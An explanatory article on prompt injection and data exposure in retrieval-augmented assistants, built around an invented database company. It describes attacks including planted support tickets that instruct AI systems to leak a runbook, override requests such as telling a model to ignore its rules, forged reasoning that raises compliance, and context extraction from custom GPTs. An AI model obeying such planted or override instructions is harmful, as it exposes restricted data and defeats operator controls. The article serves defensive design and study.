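# Prompt injection and document exposure in assistants that search public and restricted files

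## How an assistant combines instructions, questions and documents

Many organisations run an assistant that answers questions from their own files. It combines a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting one small piece at a time, with a search system that gives the model relevant parts of documents. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), dates from 2020. It appeals to organisations because they can update a procedure by replacing a file, without retraining the model, and because the assistant can point readers to the document behind an answer.

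This arrangement creates two security problems. The first is exposure, in which restricted text reaches someone who has no right to see it, whatever the cause. The second is prompt injection, in which a user, a document or a web page supplies commands that their author has no authority to give, and the model may carry them out. An injected command can cause an exposure, but exposures can also happen without an attacker. For example, if someone sets the wrong access rule on a folder, the assistant can reveal restricted text from it in answer to an ordinary question.

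### An invented company

Fennimore, an invented company, rents out databases to other businesses. Its customers and staff use the same assistant, which searches a single collection of documents. The collection includes a public status guide, which explains the company's status page and what customers should expect during an outage. It also includes an internal runbook for database failover, the switch from a failed main database to a standby copy. Runbooks give step-by-step operating procedures and often name systems, accounts and emergency measures. The other documents are support tickets, which anyone can submit through a web form.

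| Document | Who can write it | Customer may read it | On-call engineer may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status guide | Fennimore's staff | Yes | Yes |
| Database-failover runbook | Fennimore's engineers | No | Yes |
| Support tickets | Anyone, including outsiders | No | Yes |

The tickets are the awkward item here. Only staff may read them, yet a complete stranger can put text into them.

### From question to answer

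Suppose the on-call engineer asks the assistant how long a database failover takes. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the process of answering such a question into six stages: sources, ingestion and indexing, retrieval and reranking, context assembly, generation, and delivery of the response.

Much of the work happens before anyone asks a question. Indexing software reads each document and splits it into passages, which the system stores and retrieves as units. Short passages let the search find the exact spot but lose the surrounding explanation, while long ones bring in irrelevant material and use up the limited amount of text that a model can take in. Some indexers overlap neighbouring passages so that a sentence cut at one boundary appears whole in the next passage. Splitting can also separate text from its secrecy marking. If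 the word "restricted" appears only on the runbook's cover page, the passage with step six does not contain it, so the index must store an access label with every passage for later stages to identify where the text came from.

A second, smaller model then computes an embedding of each passage. This is a long list of numbers, a vector, and the model has learned to give texts of similar meaning vectors that point in similar directions. When the engineer's question comes in, the same model turns it into a vector *q*, and the search compares *q* with the vector *p* of each passage. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

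similarity(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*p*‖)

The value is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and about 0 when the texts are largely unrelated. The system keeps the highest-scoring passages, perhaps five. Some systems add a conventional keyword search or reorder the results with another model.

The formula has no term for the person asking. If a customer types the engineer's question word for word, *q* and the ranking are identical. The runbook's paragraph on timing might come first, followed by a ticket complaining about last month's failover and then the status guide. Any difference between what the two people receive has to come from elsewhere, normally from a permission filter, which removes documents the user may not read before the model receives them. The formula also has no term for who wrote a passage. It ranks a stranger's ticket and the runbook only by closeness of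 subject, so a stranger who can guess what people will ask can write a ticket that ranks well. Of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues classified, 42 describe attacks that start this way, by planting material in the collection before any search takes place, mostly to make the system produce content of the attacker's choosing.

Next, the application assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives for one answer. It contains the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the conversation so far, the new question and the retrieved passages. Fennimore's system prompt might tell the model to answer questions about the company's databases, rely on the retrieved passages and keep internal procedures from customers. The model generates an answer from this context, and the application displays it, perhaps with links to the documents used.

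Any passage in the context can appear in that answer, whether or not it is quoted. Xu and colleagues define disclosure as releasing or reconstructing protected content beyond what its policy permits. By that definition, an accurate paraphrase of the failover steps discloses the runbook just as a copy would.

### One sequence of tokens

Before the model processes the context, software converts the system prompt, question and passages into one long sequence of tokens, each about a word or part of a word. Special tokens called role markers show where each part begins and whether it comes from the operator, the user, a tool such as the search system, or the model's own earlier replies. But these markers are also tokens in the same sequence. At each step, the model uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. That calculation includes both the operator's rule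 about internal procedures and a sentence in a stranger's ticket.

In an early demonstration of prompt injection in September 2022, Riley Goodside asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model, to translate a text into French. The text contained an instruction to output a mocking phrase instead of a translation, and the model output the phrase. It did so again after Goodside added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain such tricks.

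Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field and a careless program passes them on as part of its own query. Parameterised queries solved that problem by sending the command and the field's contents separately, so that the database engine cannot mistake one for the other. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) hoped for an equivalent for language models, with instructions in one parameter and data in another. One GPT-3 variant already had separate fields for the two, but injections in the data field still worked. By April 2023 Willison had added a note calling the idea extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture of language models. David C similarly argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National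 Cyber Security Centre, that language models do not inherently distinguish data from instructions, so prompt injection may never be fully fixed in the way SQL injection was.

The markers get their effect from training. Developers show a model many conversations in which sources conflict and reward it for following the one with priority. This priority ordering is called the instruction hierarchy. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes choosing the right instruction when two conflict from simply being able to carry out a given one. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that further training on artificial conflicts makes models keep more firmly to the higher-ranking instruction. But the resulting behavior is a learned tendency, and no separate mechanism in the model enforces it.

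Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that the internal activity of four open models depended more on how text sounded than on the role markers the software put around it. They wrapped identical copies of ordinary web text in the markers for five different roles and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the role from a model's internal activity. Because the text was the same in every copy, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. They then put user messages from 200 real conversations under the marker for tool output, which is how a command in a retrieved document would arrive. If the models' internal activity had followed the markers, the probe should have identified the messages as tool output. Instead, it gave "user" a probability of 76 to 88 percent in the four models.

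In a separate test, Ye and colleagues had models summarise a web page that contained a planted command to send off a secret file. Most of the models complied in 0 to 2 percent of attempts, and one small model in 26 percent. When the researchers kept the same command but added forged reasoning for obeying it, written to sound like the model's own, compliance rose to between 56 and 70 percent. They conclude that models resist by recognising familiar attacks, not by tracking where text comes from. The behavioural evidence covers commercial models from 2025 as well as open ones, but the internal measurements come only from open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the explanation remains an extrapolation for anything larger.

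### Permission to read, authority to instruct

At Fennimore, read permission is separate from instruction authority. Read permission is a person's right to see a document, and instruction authority is a source's right to direct the assistant. The customer has some instruction authority, because the assistant exists to answer customers' questions, but has no permission to read the runbook. The runbook has no instruction authority, even if its contents are correct.

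OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, ranks sources of instructions in detail. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, followed by its system messages, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions and defaults that any of these can override. (Fennimore's system prompt would count as a developer instruction, because OpenAI reserves "system" for its own messages.) Tool output and quoted text have no authority, so retrieved passages have none when they arrive as tool output. But the document also describes the user role as a catch-all for data that an application wants to supply, and if a developer puts passages there without quotation marks, they become harder to distinguish from the user's instructions. OpenAI presents all this as intended behaviour and acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match it.

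A user can also delegate authority to a document. An engineer may tell an assistant that can operate machines to follow a runbook, which gives the runbook's steps the engineer's authority. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user delegates to a company wiki page that an intruder has altered to include an instruction to turn off two-factor authentication. The assistant should check with the user before taking such a step.

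An injected instruction is text meant to make the model do something the text's author has no authority to request. In direct injection, the user writes the text to override the operator. In indirect injection, a third party writes it, and it arrives in a document, an email, a web page or something the user pastes. For example, a ticket might include an instruction for any AI system that processes it to add the failover steps to its reply. The engineer whose question retrieved the ticket might never notice this indirect injection.

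The security company Preamble says in an account of its own work, *5 Years of Defending AI and the Vulnerability Class*, that it reported the flaw to OpenAI on 3 May 2022. Ten days later a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, wrote of a "prompt-injection attack". Willison proposed the name independently that September, the day after Goodside's demonstration, and it came into general use; Willison (2025) has since credited the earlier tweet. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*, pointing out that an attacker can leave instructions where the assistant's search will find them, without ever talking to the assistant.

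### Commands in the question box

Text that a person types or pastes into the question box normally arrives under the user marker, so a command the person wrote can look the same as one they pasted from another source.

A customer may write that the assistant's rules no longer apply and that it should print the failover procedure. This is direct injection, because the customer wrote the command and intends the assistant to follow it. OpenAI gives the example of a tutoring program whose operator has forbidden it to give out solutions. If a student tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem, the model should keep giving hints. The student is still a user whose request for help deserves an answer, but the student cannot cancel the operator's rule.

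The engineer copies a troubleshooting note from an outside forum, pastes it in and asks for a summary. Near the bottom, in a part the engineer has not read, the note contains an instruction for AI assistants to include the names of internal machines in their reply. Greshake and colleagues described this route in 2023, citing an exploit in which a website added a command to any text a visitor copied from it. The command is an indirect injection even though it arrives in the user's own message. OpenAI's *Model Spec* treats unquoted text in a user's message as the user's instruction, so without quotation marks the stranger's command appears to have the engineer's authority. To address this, OpenAI asks for caution whenever the origin of an instruction is unclear. In its example, a user asks for a summary of a pasted article that ends with a request to search the user's email for social security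 numbers and forward them. The assistant should write the summary, mention the request and ask whether the user intended it.

Users also paste text containing commands that they want the assistant to edit or analyze rather than carry out. An engineer who pastes five steps from a runbook and asks for plainer wording wants five plainer commands back. The same engineer might paste a suspicious ticket and ask whether it is an attempt to manipulate the assistant. Neither request is a prompt injection, and the assistant would be wrong to carry out the commands or to refuse to work with the text.

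A sentence telling the assistant to ignore its rules could appear in any of these messages: as the customer's demand, as an attack in the forum note, or as text the engineer wants examined. Its role depends on who wrote it, whether the user knows it is there, and what the user has asked the assistant to do with it, so the wording alone does not settle the matter. Some researchers classify injections by the channel they arrive through, and Ye and colleagues treat injection through the user channel as direct and injection through the tool channel as indirect. Under that scheme, the forum note counts as direct injection, and the engineer who pasted it looks like the attacker. Classifying by author avoids this mistake but requires knowing where the pasted text came from, which the message may not show.

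## What the design implies about reading and instructing

Argument alone can settle part of the question of who sees what. Let *D* be Fennimore's whole collection and *A*(*u*) the documents in it that user *u* may read. For the customer, *A*(*u*) is only the status guide; for the on-call engineer, it is everything. If *C* is the set of documents whose passages enter the context, the permission filter has to guarantee that

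*C* ⊆ *A*(*u*)

The model computes an answer from the context, its trained weights and some random choices. If the runbook's text is in none of these, the answer cannot quote it. This holds even if the customer claims to be an engineer or pastes in a page of override commands, and even if the model follows every injected instruction.

Two small gaps remain. The model might generate a standard failover procedure that happens to match the one in the runbook. And because access rules apply to documents rather than to the facts in them, if an employee copies a runbook paragraph into the status guide, the filter will let it through for every user.

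*A Security Model for Full-Text File System Search in Multi-User Environments* (Büttcher and Clarke, 2005) gives a stricter version of the rule for search on computers that several people share. It defines a result as inconsistent with a user's view if any aspect of it, even the order of the files, depends on files the user cannot read. By this standard, Fennimore should be able to rewrite or delete the runbook without the customer noticing any change. Keeping runbook text out of the context is not enough, because hidden documents can still affect which readable passages the search selects.

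### Conditions for the guarantee

The filter checks each user against a document's label, so it fails if the label is wrong. In Azure AI Search, Microsoft's search service, access depends on permission data indexed with each document, according to Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search*. For files from SharePoint, Microsoft's document store, the service supports up to 1,000 permission entries per file, and Microsoft warns that the service may not enforce entries beyond that limit.

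Permissions also have to be current. Azure AI Search can enforce sensitivity labels, a separate system of markings, but Microsoft notes that it uses the labels as they stood when the indexing software last ran. Amazon's Bedrock service determines a user's groups from data it crawled earlier, according to AWS's *Document-level access controls*. Suppose a Fennimore engineer moves to the sales team at nine in the morning and the index next copies permissions at midnight. For those fifteen hours, the filter applies the old *A*(*u*), and the former engineer can still get answers from the runbook.

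A cache can bypass the filter. *MemBoost* (2026) describes semantic caching, in which a system stores past questions with their answers and returns a stored answer when a new question is similar enough. If the engineer asks how long a failover takes and a customer later asks much the same thing, the customer could receive the engineer's answer without any search. Fennimore could prevent this by keeping a separate cache for each set of permissions. Some systems also reuse the model's intermediate calculations for a piece of text. *KVShareArena* (2026) points out that these calculations may reveal the text to anyone who can read or probe them, and that a faster response can hint at what another user has sent, though the paper does not measure either risk.

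If the assistant saves notes from the engineer's conversation to memory, or the indexing software summarises everything about failover, the new text needs its own access label. The safe choice is to show it only to people who may read every source behind it. Collections that store facts as a graph of linked entries need a similar precaution, because an entry from the status guide may link to one from the runbook. Xu and colleagues list a defence called *Retrieval Pivot*, which checks authorisation at each link between entries.

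Fine-tuning, or further training on a company's own documents, puts information into the model's weights, where a permission filter cannot reach it. In *Position*, a 2025 paper from Microsoft, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues propose that a company give a fine-tuned model only to people who are allowed to read every document in its training set. They point out that a model can reveal a restricted policy by paraphrasing it, even if it has not memorised a sentence of it.

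This rule forces a trade-off between how many documents a model is trained on and how many people can use it. If Fennimore trains a model on the status guide alone, everyone can use it, but adding the runbook would limit it to engineers. Bhatt and colleagues look for a set of documents and a set of people such that every person may read every document. Finding the largest such combination is impractically slow in big collections, so they take each access list already in use, gather all the documents that everyone on it may read, and then add anyone else who may read them all. Microsoft offers a version of this method in Copilot Tuning.

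### Answers with more than one reader

An email drafted by an assistant has at least two readers, the user and the recipient. In an example from Bhatt and colleagues, Bob emails Alice to suggest a meeting and hides an instruction in the message telling her assistant to look up a project's revenue and propose a date that matches the figure. When Alice asks her assistant to draft a reply, it finds the figure, 7 million dollars, in her mailbox and suggests 7 May. The reply looks ordinary to Alice, so she sends it, and Bob learns the revenue. Alice is allowed to read everything in the assistant's context, so a filter that checks only her permissions removes nothing.

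Their remedy, participant-aware access control, requires that everyone involved in the interaction may read each document the model receives. For a group of users *u*₁ to *u*ₙ, the condition becomes

*C* ⊆ *A*(*u*₁) ∩ *A*(*u*₂) ∩ … ∩ *A*(*u*ₙ)

Bob isn't allowed to see the revenue figure, so the system must leave it out or get Alice's explicit consent. Asking for consent will help only if the request names the document Bob isn't allowed to read, because Alice has already looked at the draft and found nothing wrong with it.

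The rule can exclude a great deal. When Fennimore's engineer asks for a draft reply to a customer's ticket, the status guide is the only document that both the engineer and the customer may read. Taken literally, the rule excludes even the ticket, since Fennimore does not let customers read tickets. The company would need finer labels that let each customer read their own tickets. The system also has to know the recipients before it assembles the context, and it cannot stop a person from later forwarding the answer.

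### Where to put the check

A developer can put the permission check at four points, which differ in whether the model ever receives restricted text.

| Place of the check | Restricted text reaches the model | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Before search | No | Access rules in the search system |
| After search | No, if the filter works | Access rules applied to the results |
| On the finished answer | Yes | Software that inspects the answer |
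| In the system prompt only | Yes | The model |

A developer can enforce permissions before search by storing access attributes with each passage or by keeping restricted material in a separate index. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers stored attributes adequate if the organisation can assure their integrity, but a change of policy may mean rewriting them for every passage. It rates separate indexes as strong protection for the most sensitive material, though they involve duplicate documents and a growing number of indexes.

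Checking after search is the easiest option to build, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* judges it insufficient on its own. By then the search system has already returned the forbidden passages, so a single faulty filter would let them through to the model. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting RAG systems, concludes that late checks are far riskier than early ones.

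A check on the finished answer is harder to get right, because the model has already used the restricted text. Software can recognise a copied paragraph or an account number, but a paraphrase has no fixed wording to match, and a detail such as "7 May" looks harmless. Bhatt and colleagues add that such filters don't check what the recipient is allowed to read. Removing sensitive fields may not be enough, since, as *Permit* (2026) notes, models can recombine information or infer what is missing.

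If the line about internal procedures in Fennimore's system prompt is the only safeguard, secrecy depends on the model's learned tendency to obey the operator. In conventional access control, fixed rules determine exactly what each user gets, and *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) treats how reliably language models can follow such rules as an open question. Adding more AI does not remove the uncertainty. *ARBITER* (2025) added AI-driven checks to conventional roles throughout a RAG system and reported 85 percent accuracy on a synthetic set of roles, which is lower than deployment would require.

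Developers can also combine these placements. The example system in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* uses stored attributes during search, then checks the results again, and keeps its restricted documents in a separate index.

### When three of five passages disappear

Suppose Fennimore checks permissions after search, and a customer asks how long a database failover takes. The search returns its five closest passages:

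| Rank | Passage | Customer may read it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runbook: duration of each step | No |
| 2 | Ticket: complaint about last month's failover | No |
| 3 | Status guide: what to expect in an outage | Yes |
| 4 | Runbook: checks before a failover | No |
| 5 | Status guide: how to receive updates | Yes |

The filter removes three passages and leaves two. If the check had come before the search, the system would have added the next three status-guide passages, provided the guide had that many. Microsoft's *Add a filter to a vector query in Azure AI Search* explains that filtering first guarantees the requested number of results if enough exist, while filtering the overall top results afterwards can leave none. OpenSearch's *Filtering vector search results* also warns that filtering afterwards may return significantly fewer results than requested.

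The customer may just get a poorer answer. But if the assistant lists its sources, seeing two links instead of the usual five suggests that three hidden passages matched the question more closely than the next passage the customer could have read. By asking about different subjects and counting the links, a customer might learn that Fennimore has restricted documents about, for example, closing one of its products.

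This evidence is weak because a system may also shorten the list by removing duplicates or dropping passages below a minimum similarity. Even the closest hidden passages may have little to do with the question. Fennimore could make shortfalls rarer by retrieving 50 passages, filtering them and keeping the best five that remain.

Hidden documents can also influence how results are ranked. Keyword search usually gives more weight to rare words, and if it counts rarity across the whole collection, a readable file's score depends partly on files the user cannot see. Büttcher and Clarke showed that a user could work out how many hidden files contain a particular word. In their example, an industrial spy learns, without reading any files, which chemicals a company is using in a secret process. Their solution was to calculate the ranking only from files the user may read.

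A more recent paper, *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (Espiritu and Cash, 2026), goes beyond counting words. It describes filtering after search as *P*(*Q*(*D*)), where the query *Q* runs on all the data *D* and the policy *P* then removes what the user may not see. In laboratory tests, Espiritu and Cash recovered hidden database records from response times and approximate document text from search scores. Their attacks work best when the attacker can query the database directly, and they leave open whether the attacks would work through an application that permits only a fixed set of queries. Fennimore's customers see written answers without search scores, so the result is a warning about the underlying search system but does not establish that customers could reconstruct the runbook.

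Filtering first can slow a search. In Microsoft's tests on a million documents, it was about seven times slower than filtering afterwards when the filter kept less than 2 percent of the collection, because the search had to explore more of its index to find enough permitted neighbours. Büttcher and Clarke found the opposite pattern in keyword search. Their safer method was 54 to 74 percent slower when the user could read every file, but 18 to 36 percent faster when the user could read only a tenth of them, because it had fewer files to score. Separate indexes avoid the influence of hidden documents altogether, but someone has to maintain them all.

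### A ticket that passes the filter

Even a perfect permission filter does not protect the engineer from a malicious ticket, because the ticket belongs to *A*(engineer) and the filter correctly lets it through. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for planted text to change an answer: the search must retrieve it, and it must mislead the model once it is in the context. A permission filter adds only the requirement that the user be allowed to read the document, and engineers need to read tickets.

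The possible harm depends on what the assistant can do. If it only displays its answer to the engineer, the ticket's request for the failover steps won't expose the runbook to anyone without permission. The ticket could still make the answer wrong, for example by supplying a false time for the failover.

If the assistant can also post replies to tickets, the injected instruction might cause it to send the steps to the stranger who wrote the instruction. A participant-aware check at the start would find only one reader, the engineer, because the stranger becomes a reader only when the model follows the ticket. The system therefore needs a second check, of the actual recipient's permissions, before it sends anything. An assistant that can operate machines might even start a failover on the stranger's behalf, which read permissions do not address.

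### The confused deputy

Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because someone else tricks it into misusing its own authority. The name comes from an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold computing time, which Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* recounted in 1988. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing file. A customer gave the billing file's name for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

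The customer had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did. Hardy traces the problem to the compiler acting with authority from both the customer and the company, without any way to keep the two apart. He recommends capabilities, tokens that identify a file and authorise the program to use it. The compiler would use one from the company to write statistics and one from the customer to write debugging output. A customer without access to the billing file could not supply a capability for it.

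Recent definitions differ on whether the ticket case counts. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses the term when an assistant uses its greater permissions to get a logged-in user something the user lacks permission for, such as when an employee asks to see everyone's salary. The ticket case falls outside this definition because the engineer has permission to read the runbook. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) uses a broader definition that covers any agent whose legitimate authority an attacker redirects through injected content: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

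The difference affects the remedy. If the assistant always acts with the current user's permissions, the employee cannot use it to see the salaries. This does not protect against the ticket, because the stranger wants to use the engineer's permissions.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how this can happen in a chain of programs. A user asks an assistant to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains a request for a payment. The assistant passes the request to a second program that handles finance, but leaves out the restriction that the task was read-only. The payment service receives valid credentials and pays. It can verify which program sent the request, but not that the request originated in an email.

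Hardy's solution works because a programmer can specify which capability the compiler should use for each file. A language model's calculation has no equivalent point where the engineer's question and the ticket stay separate. For this reason, David C of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. He argues that an organisation can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but with a language model it can only make confusion less likely and limit the damage.

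### What the NCSC's claim leaves open

David C says only that it is "very possible" that a complete fix will never come. His reasoning supports this claim for current models. If a model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data, nobody can cite one as proof that the model will ignore every planted instruction. Blocking known attack phrases does not prove this either, because an attacker can always find another wording. But his argument does not establish how often attacks succeed, and it does not rule out a fix in a future model with a different architecture.

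It also doesn't rule out guarantees that software enforces outside the model. Under the *A*(*u*) argument, for example, a successful injection cannot reveal runbook text if the customer's context contains none. Similarly, an assistant without credentials for the database cannot start a failover, whatever instructions a ticket contains. David C himself asks designers to concentrate on fixed safeguards like these, which constrain the system's actions.

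He also endorses a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. At Fennimore, an assistant that had read a stranger's ticket could then do only what the stranger may do, so it could not open the runbook or operate the database. The order of reading matters because lowering the assistant's privileges does not remove runbook text already in the context.

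Participant-aware access control limits the assistant based on who will read its output, while this rule limits it based on who wrote its input. Together they would make it much harder to extract the runbook through a ticket, but they would also stop the engineer from asking a question that needs both documents. Some designs try to keep the assistant more useful by fixing its sequence of actions before it reads untrusted text, but Bhatt and colleagues argue that Bob's meeting-date trick would still work against one of them, CaMeL.

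Limits on privileges also don't stop the assistant from giving false information. If a ticket causes the model to report that a failover takes two minutes when it takes forty, the engineer may make a bad decision even though the assistant has not opened a forbidden document or performed a forbidden action.

### From argument to deployment

Fennimore can use these arguments to list the ways a customer might have received runbook text: a wrong label, an outdated permission, a shared cache, a fine-tuned model or a missing check. It cannot use them to determine which one was responsible or how often each occurs. According to the survey *Protection Is Not One Event*, leakage quickly returns when the permission data is imperfect or a system has to infer permissions from ordinary language, and even a system with no unauthorised retrieval may still have problems with its answers to authorised users.

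Product documentation cannot establish how a particular company's assistant filters files, because the same product may behave differently from one company to another. In Azure AI Search, indexes created since about 15 October 2023 filter before search by default, while older ones filter afterwards unless their owners rebuild them. Two companies could therefore describe their assistants in the same way while only one has the stronger protection of filtering before search.

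## Experiments on keeping restricted documents from the wrong user

Early experiments measured how easily a user could get an assistant to repeat the passages its search had found. In *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built RAG systems around ten open models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The systems searched a collection of 1,165 Wikipedia articles created after 1 November 2023. The models were unlikely to have seen these articles in training, so any text they copied almost certainly came from the collection.

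The attacker was an ordinary user who knew nothing about the collection and had access only to the question box. Each message combined one of 230 old factual questions, which made the search return passages, with a request to copy out everything before the question. Because the software placed the retrieved passages ahead of the user's message, a model that complied would reveal them.

The researchers scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. A score of 100 means an exact copy. Nine of the ten models scored above 70, and Qwen1.5 72B scored 99. For four models, the researchers also tested the version from before instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. Instruction tuning raised the score by about 66 points on average, so the tuned versions copied out far more of their context.

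Qi and colleagues found that a system prompt forbidding Llama 3 8B from repeating anything in its context barely reduced extraction. The amount of distinct text they extracted, relative to the original, fell from 88.9 to 87.6 percent. A technique that makes the model less sensitive to where text appears in the context reduced it to 58.0 percent, and combining the two reduced it to 52.3 percent.

The researchers also attacked custom GPTs, assistants that people build on ChatGPT by uploading their own files. The original request failed there, but a revised one, which asked the assistant to run its file search and print the result, worked on all 25 GPTs they chose. It took one message on 17 of them and two on the other eight. With 100 queries, they extracted 42 percent of a 77,000-word novel (about 32,000 words) from one GPT and 3 percent of the Wikipedia collection, which was twenty times as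 long (about 50,000 words extracted), from another.

The GPT results date from March 2024, and the open models are of similar age, so the success rates cannot be used to predict how a current assistant would respond. The experiments measured only whether an attacker could extract a passage from the assistant's context. They did not test whether a user could obtain documents restricted to others, because each assistant searched the same files for everyone.

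### Treating retrieved text as disclosed

Blocking exact copies of protected text does not stop the facts in it from leaking. In a 2026 experiment with 192 documents, *Protection Is Not One Event* tested software that removes any run of eight words matching a protected source. Small open models copied long stretches of protected text in 64 to 89 percent of cases without the software, and in none with it. But an attacker who could send three messages, adapting each to the previous reply, still recovered 48 percent of the hidden facts from Qwen3-8B. The figure after one message was 3 percent, so a single-question test would have greatly overstated the protection.

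Fennimore should therefore treat any passage that enters a customer's context as disclosed to that customer, and rely on the permission filter to keep the runbook out.

### Checks in the database

In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) tested a system shared by several tenants, meaning separate customers or business units. Without such a filter, between 98 and 100 percent of their test queries returned another tenant's data. Checking the user's attributes before the search, and each passage's attributes during or after it, eliminated the leaks. Their design accounts for a malicious tenant who uses prompt injection, and it assumes that the model may leak anything it receives. It also assumes that the login system identifies each tenant correctly and that every document has the right owner on record.

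Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, compared two places to apply the tenant filter, using 50,000 documents divided among 20 tenants. In the first version, application code combined the results of separate searches and applied the filter. In the second, the PostgreSQL database engine applied the filter as part of the search. Over 1,000 queries, the first version leaked another tenant's documents 0.2 percent of the time and the second never did. The leaks came from simulated programming errors in the application's filter, not from an attacker, so the 0.2 percent reflects how the researchers simulated those errors and does not estimate how often real filters fail.

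The numbers are also too small to carry much weight, because 0.2 percent of 1,000 queries is two queries. If the second version had leaked at the same rate, the chance of seeing no leaks at all would still have been

0.998¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.14

or about one in seven. The better reason to prefer the engine is that it never returns the forbidden rows, which leaves the application nothing to filter out. Even this depends on how developers set it up. The example query in Budigi and Sirigiri's paper names the tenant in an ordinary search condition, which a programmer could leave out of the next query. PostgreSQL's row-level security avoids this by attaching the condition to the table, so the engine applies it to every query from an ordinary account.

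The baselines in these two studies differ by a factor of about 500 because one had no filter and the other had a filter that occasionally failed. *Protection Is Not One Event* cites a third figure, from a 2026 study by Namboothiri, in which systems that searched first and filtered afterwards exposed unauthorised text in 86.1 percent of basic queries. The survey groups this study with those that measure access and retrieval, not the wording of answers, so the figure does not mean that 86 percent of answers contained restricted text. To estimate how much a filter would improve its own system, a company first needs to know which of these baselines the system resembles.

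### Letting a model judge the user's role

Keeping labels up to date is laborious, and some developers would prefer to describe each role in plain language and let a model decide what a user may ask. *ARBITER* tested this with 603 spell descriptions from the game Dungeons & Dragons. Each spell is tagged with the types of character that can cast it, and these types served as the roles. A wizard may ask about Fireball, for example, but not about a healing spell reserved for clerics and paladins. A model checks the question against the user's role before the search and checks the answer at the end.

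Of the 389 test questions, the system should have blocked 261 and answered 128. The questions included direct requests, indirect descriptions and vague queries, but no deliberate attempts to manipulate the filter. With Qwen2.5-14B, the best of four small models, the system reached 85 percent accuracy and an F1 score of 0.89. F1 combines precision, the share of blocked questions that the system was right to block, with recall, the share of forbidden questions that it blocked.

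F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The baseline was a conventional filter that checked for an exact match between the user's role and the document's tags, with the same model writing the answers. It reached 91 percent accuracy and an F1 score of 0.93. The published precision and recall are enough to estimate the number of mistakes of each kind. The last row is calculated for a hypothetical system that refuses every question.

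| Method | Accuracy | F1 | Forbidden questions let through (of 261) | Permitted questions blocked (of 128) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based role checks | 85% | 0.89 | About 24 | About 35 |
| Exact match on tags | 91% | 0.93 | About 5 | About 32 |
| Refusing everything | 67% | 0.80 | 0 | 128 |

The first two filters blocked nearly the same number of legitimate questions, so most of the six-point gap in accuracy comes from leaks. The model-based checks let through four or five times as many forbidden questions. A system that refuses every question gets an F1 score of 0.80, because two thirds of the test questions should be refused.

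The exact match sometimes rejected a legitimate question because the search had discarded the relevant spell as too dissimilar. It also leaked when the answering model did not follow its instructions and described a spell from memory. This was possible because the game's rules are public. A model that was not trained on Fennimore's runbook could not describe it from memory, so a conventional filter might leak less at Fennimore than it did in the experiment.

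### Why 85 percent is not enough

The model-based checks let through about 9 percent of forbidden questions. If each attempt had an independent 9 percent chance of success, a customer who asked in ten different ways would have a 61 percent chance of getting at least one answer:

1 − 0.91¹⁰ ≈ 0.61

Real attempts are not independent. Some questions might fail however often the customer rewords them, while a customer who learns from each refusal might succeed more often than the formula predicts. An average over 389 questions therefore does not measure the risk from one persistent customer.

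A deterministic check gives the same result for the same person and document, however the person words the question. A bad label, an outdated group or a programming error can still make it wrong, but an administrator can look for and correct these faults, and each correction applies to every later question. A learned filter can misjudge an unexpected phrasing even when its description of every role is accurate. Testing can find some of these phrasings, but not all. *ARBITER* notes that the gap may be unacceptable for classified documents or heavily regulated finance, where even a few leaks are too many.

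### Documents of mixed sensitivity

Deterministic checks have a different weakness because each label covers a whole document or passage. Suppose one paragraph of Fennimore's runbook gives the expected length of a failover and names the administrator account engineers use for it. Customers would benefit from the first detail but should not see the second, and a permission filter can only release or withhold the whole paragraph.

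*SD-RAG* (Al Masoud, Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) uses one model to redact retrieved text before another model generates the answer. The document owner writes rules in ordinary language, such as "hide doctors' names", and the software attaches each rule to the passages closest to it in meaning. After a search, the redacting model applies the rules to the retrieved passages, and the answering model receives only the redacted text. The redacting model never receives the user's message, so commands in that message cannot influence it.

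The researchers tested this on 20 short synthetic articles with two open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The attacker was a user who told the model to ignore its instructions and output its entire context. The baseline put the rules, the unredacted text and the user's message into a single prompt. The researchers measured privacy as the share of relevant rules that an answer complied with, and completeness as how closely the answer matched the facts in a safe reference answer.

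| Method | Privacy, ordinary question | Privacy, injected question | Completeness, ordinary question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
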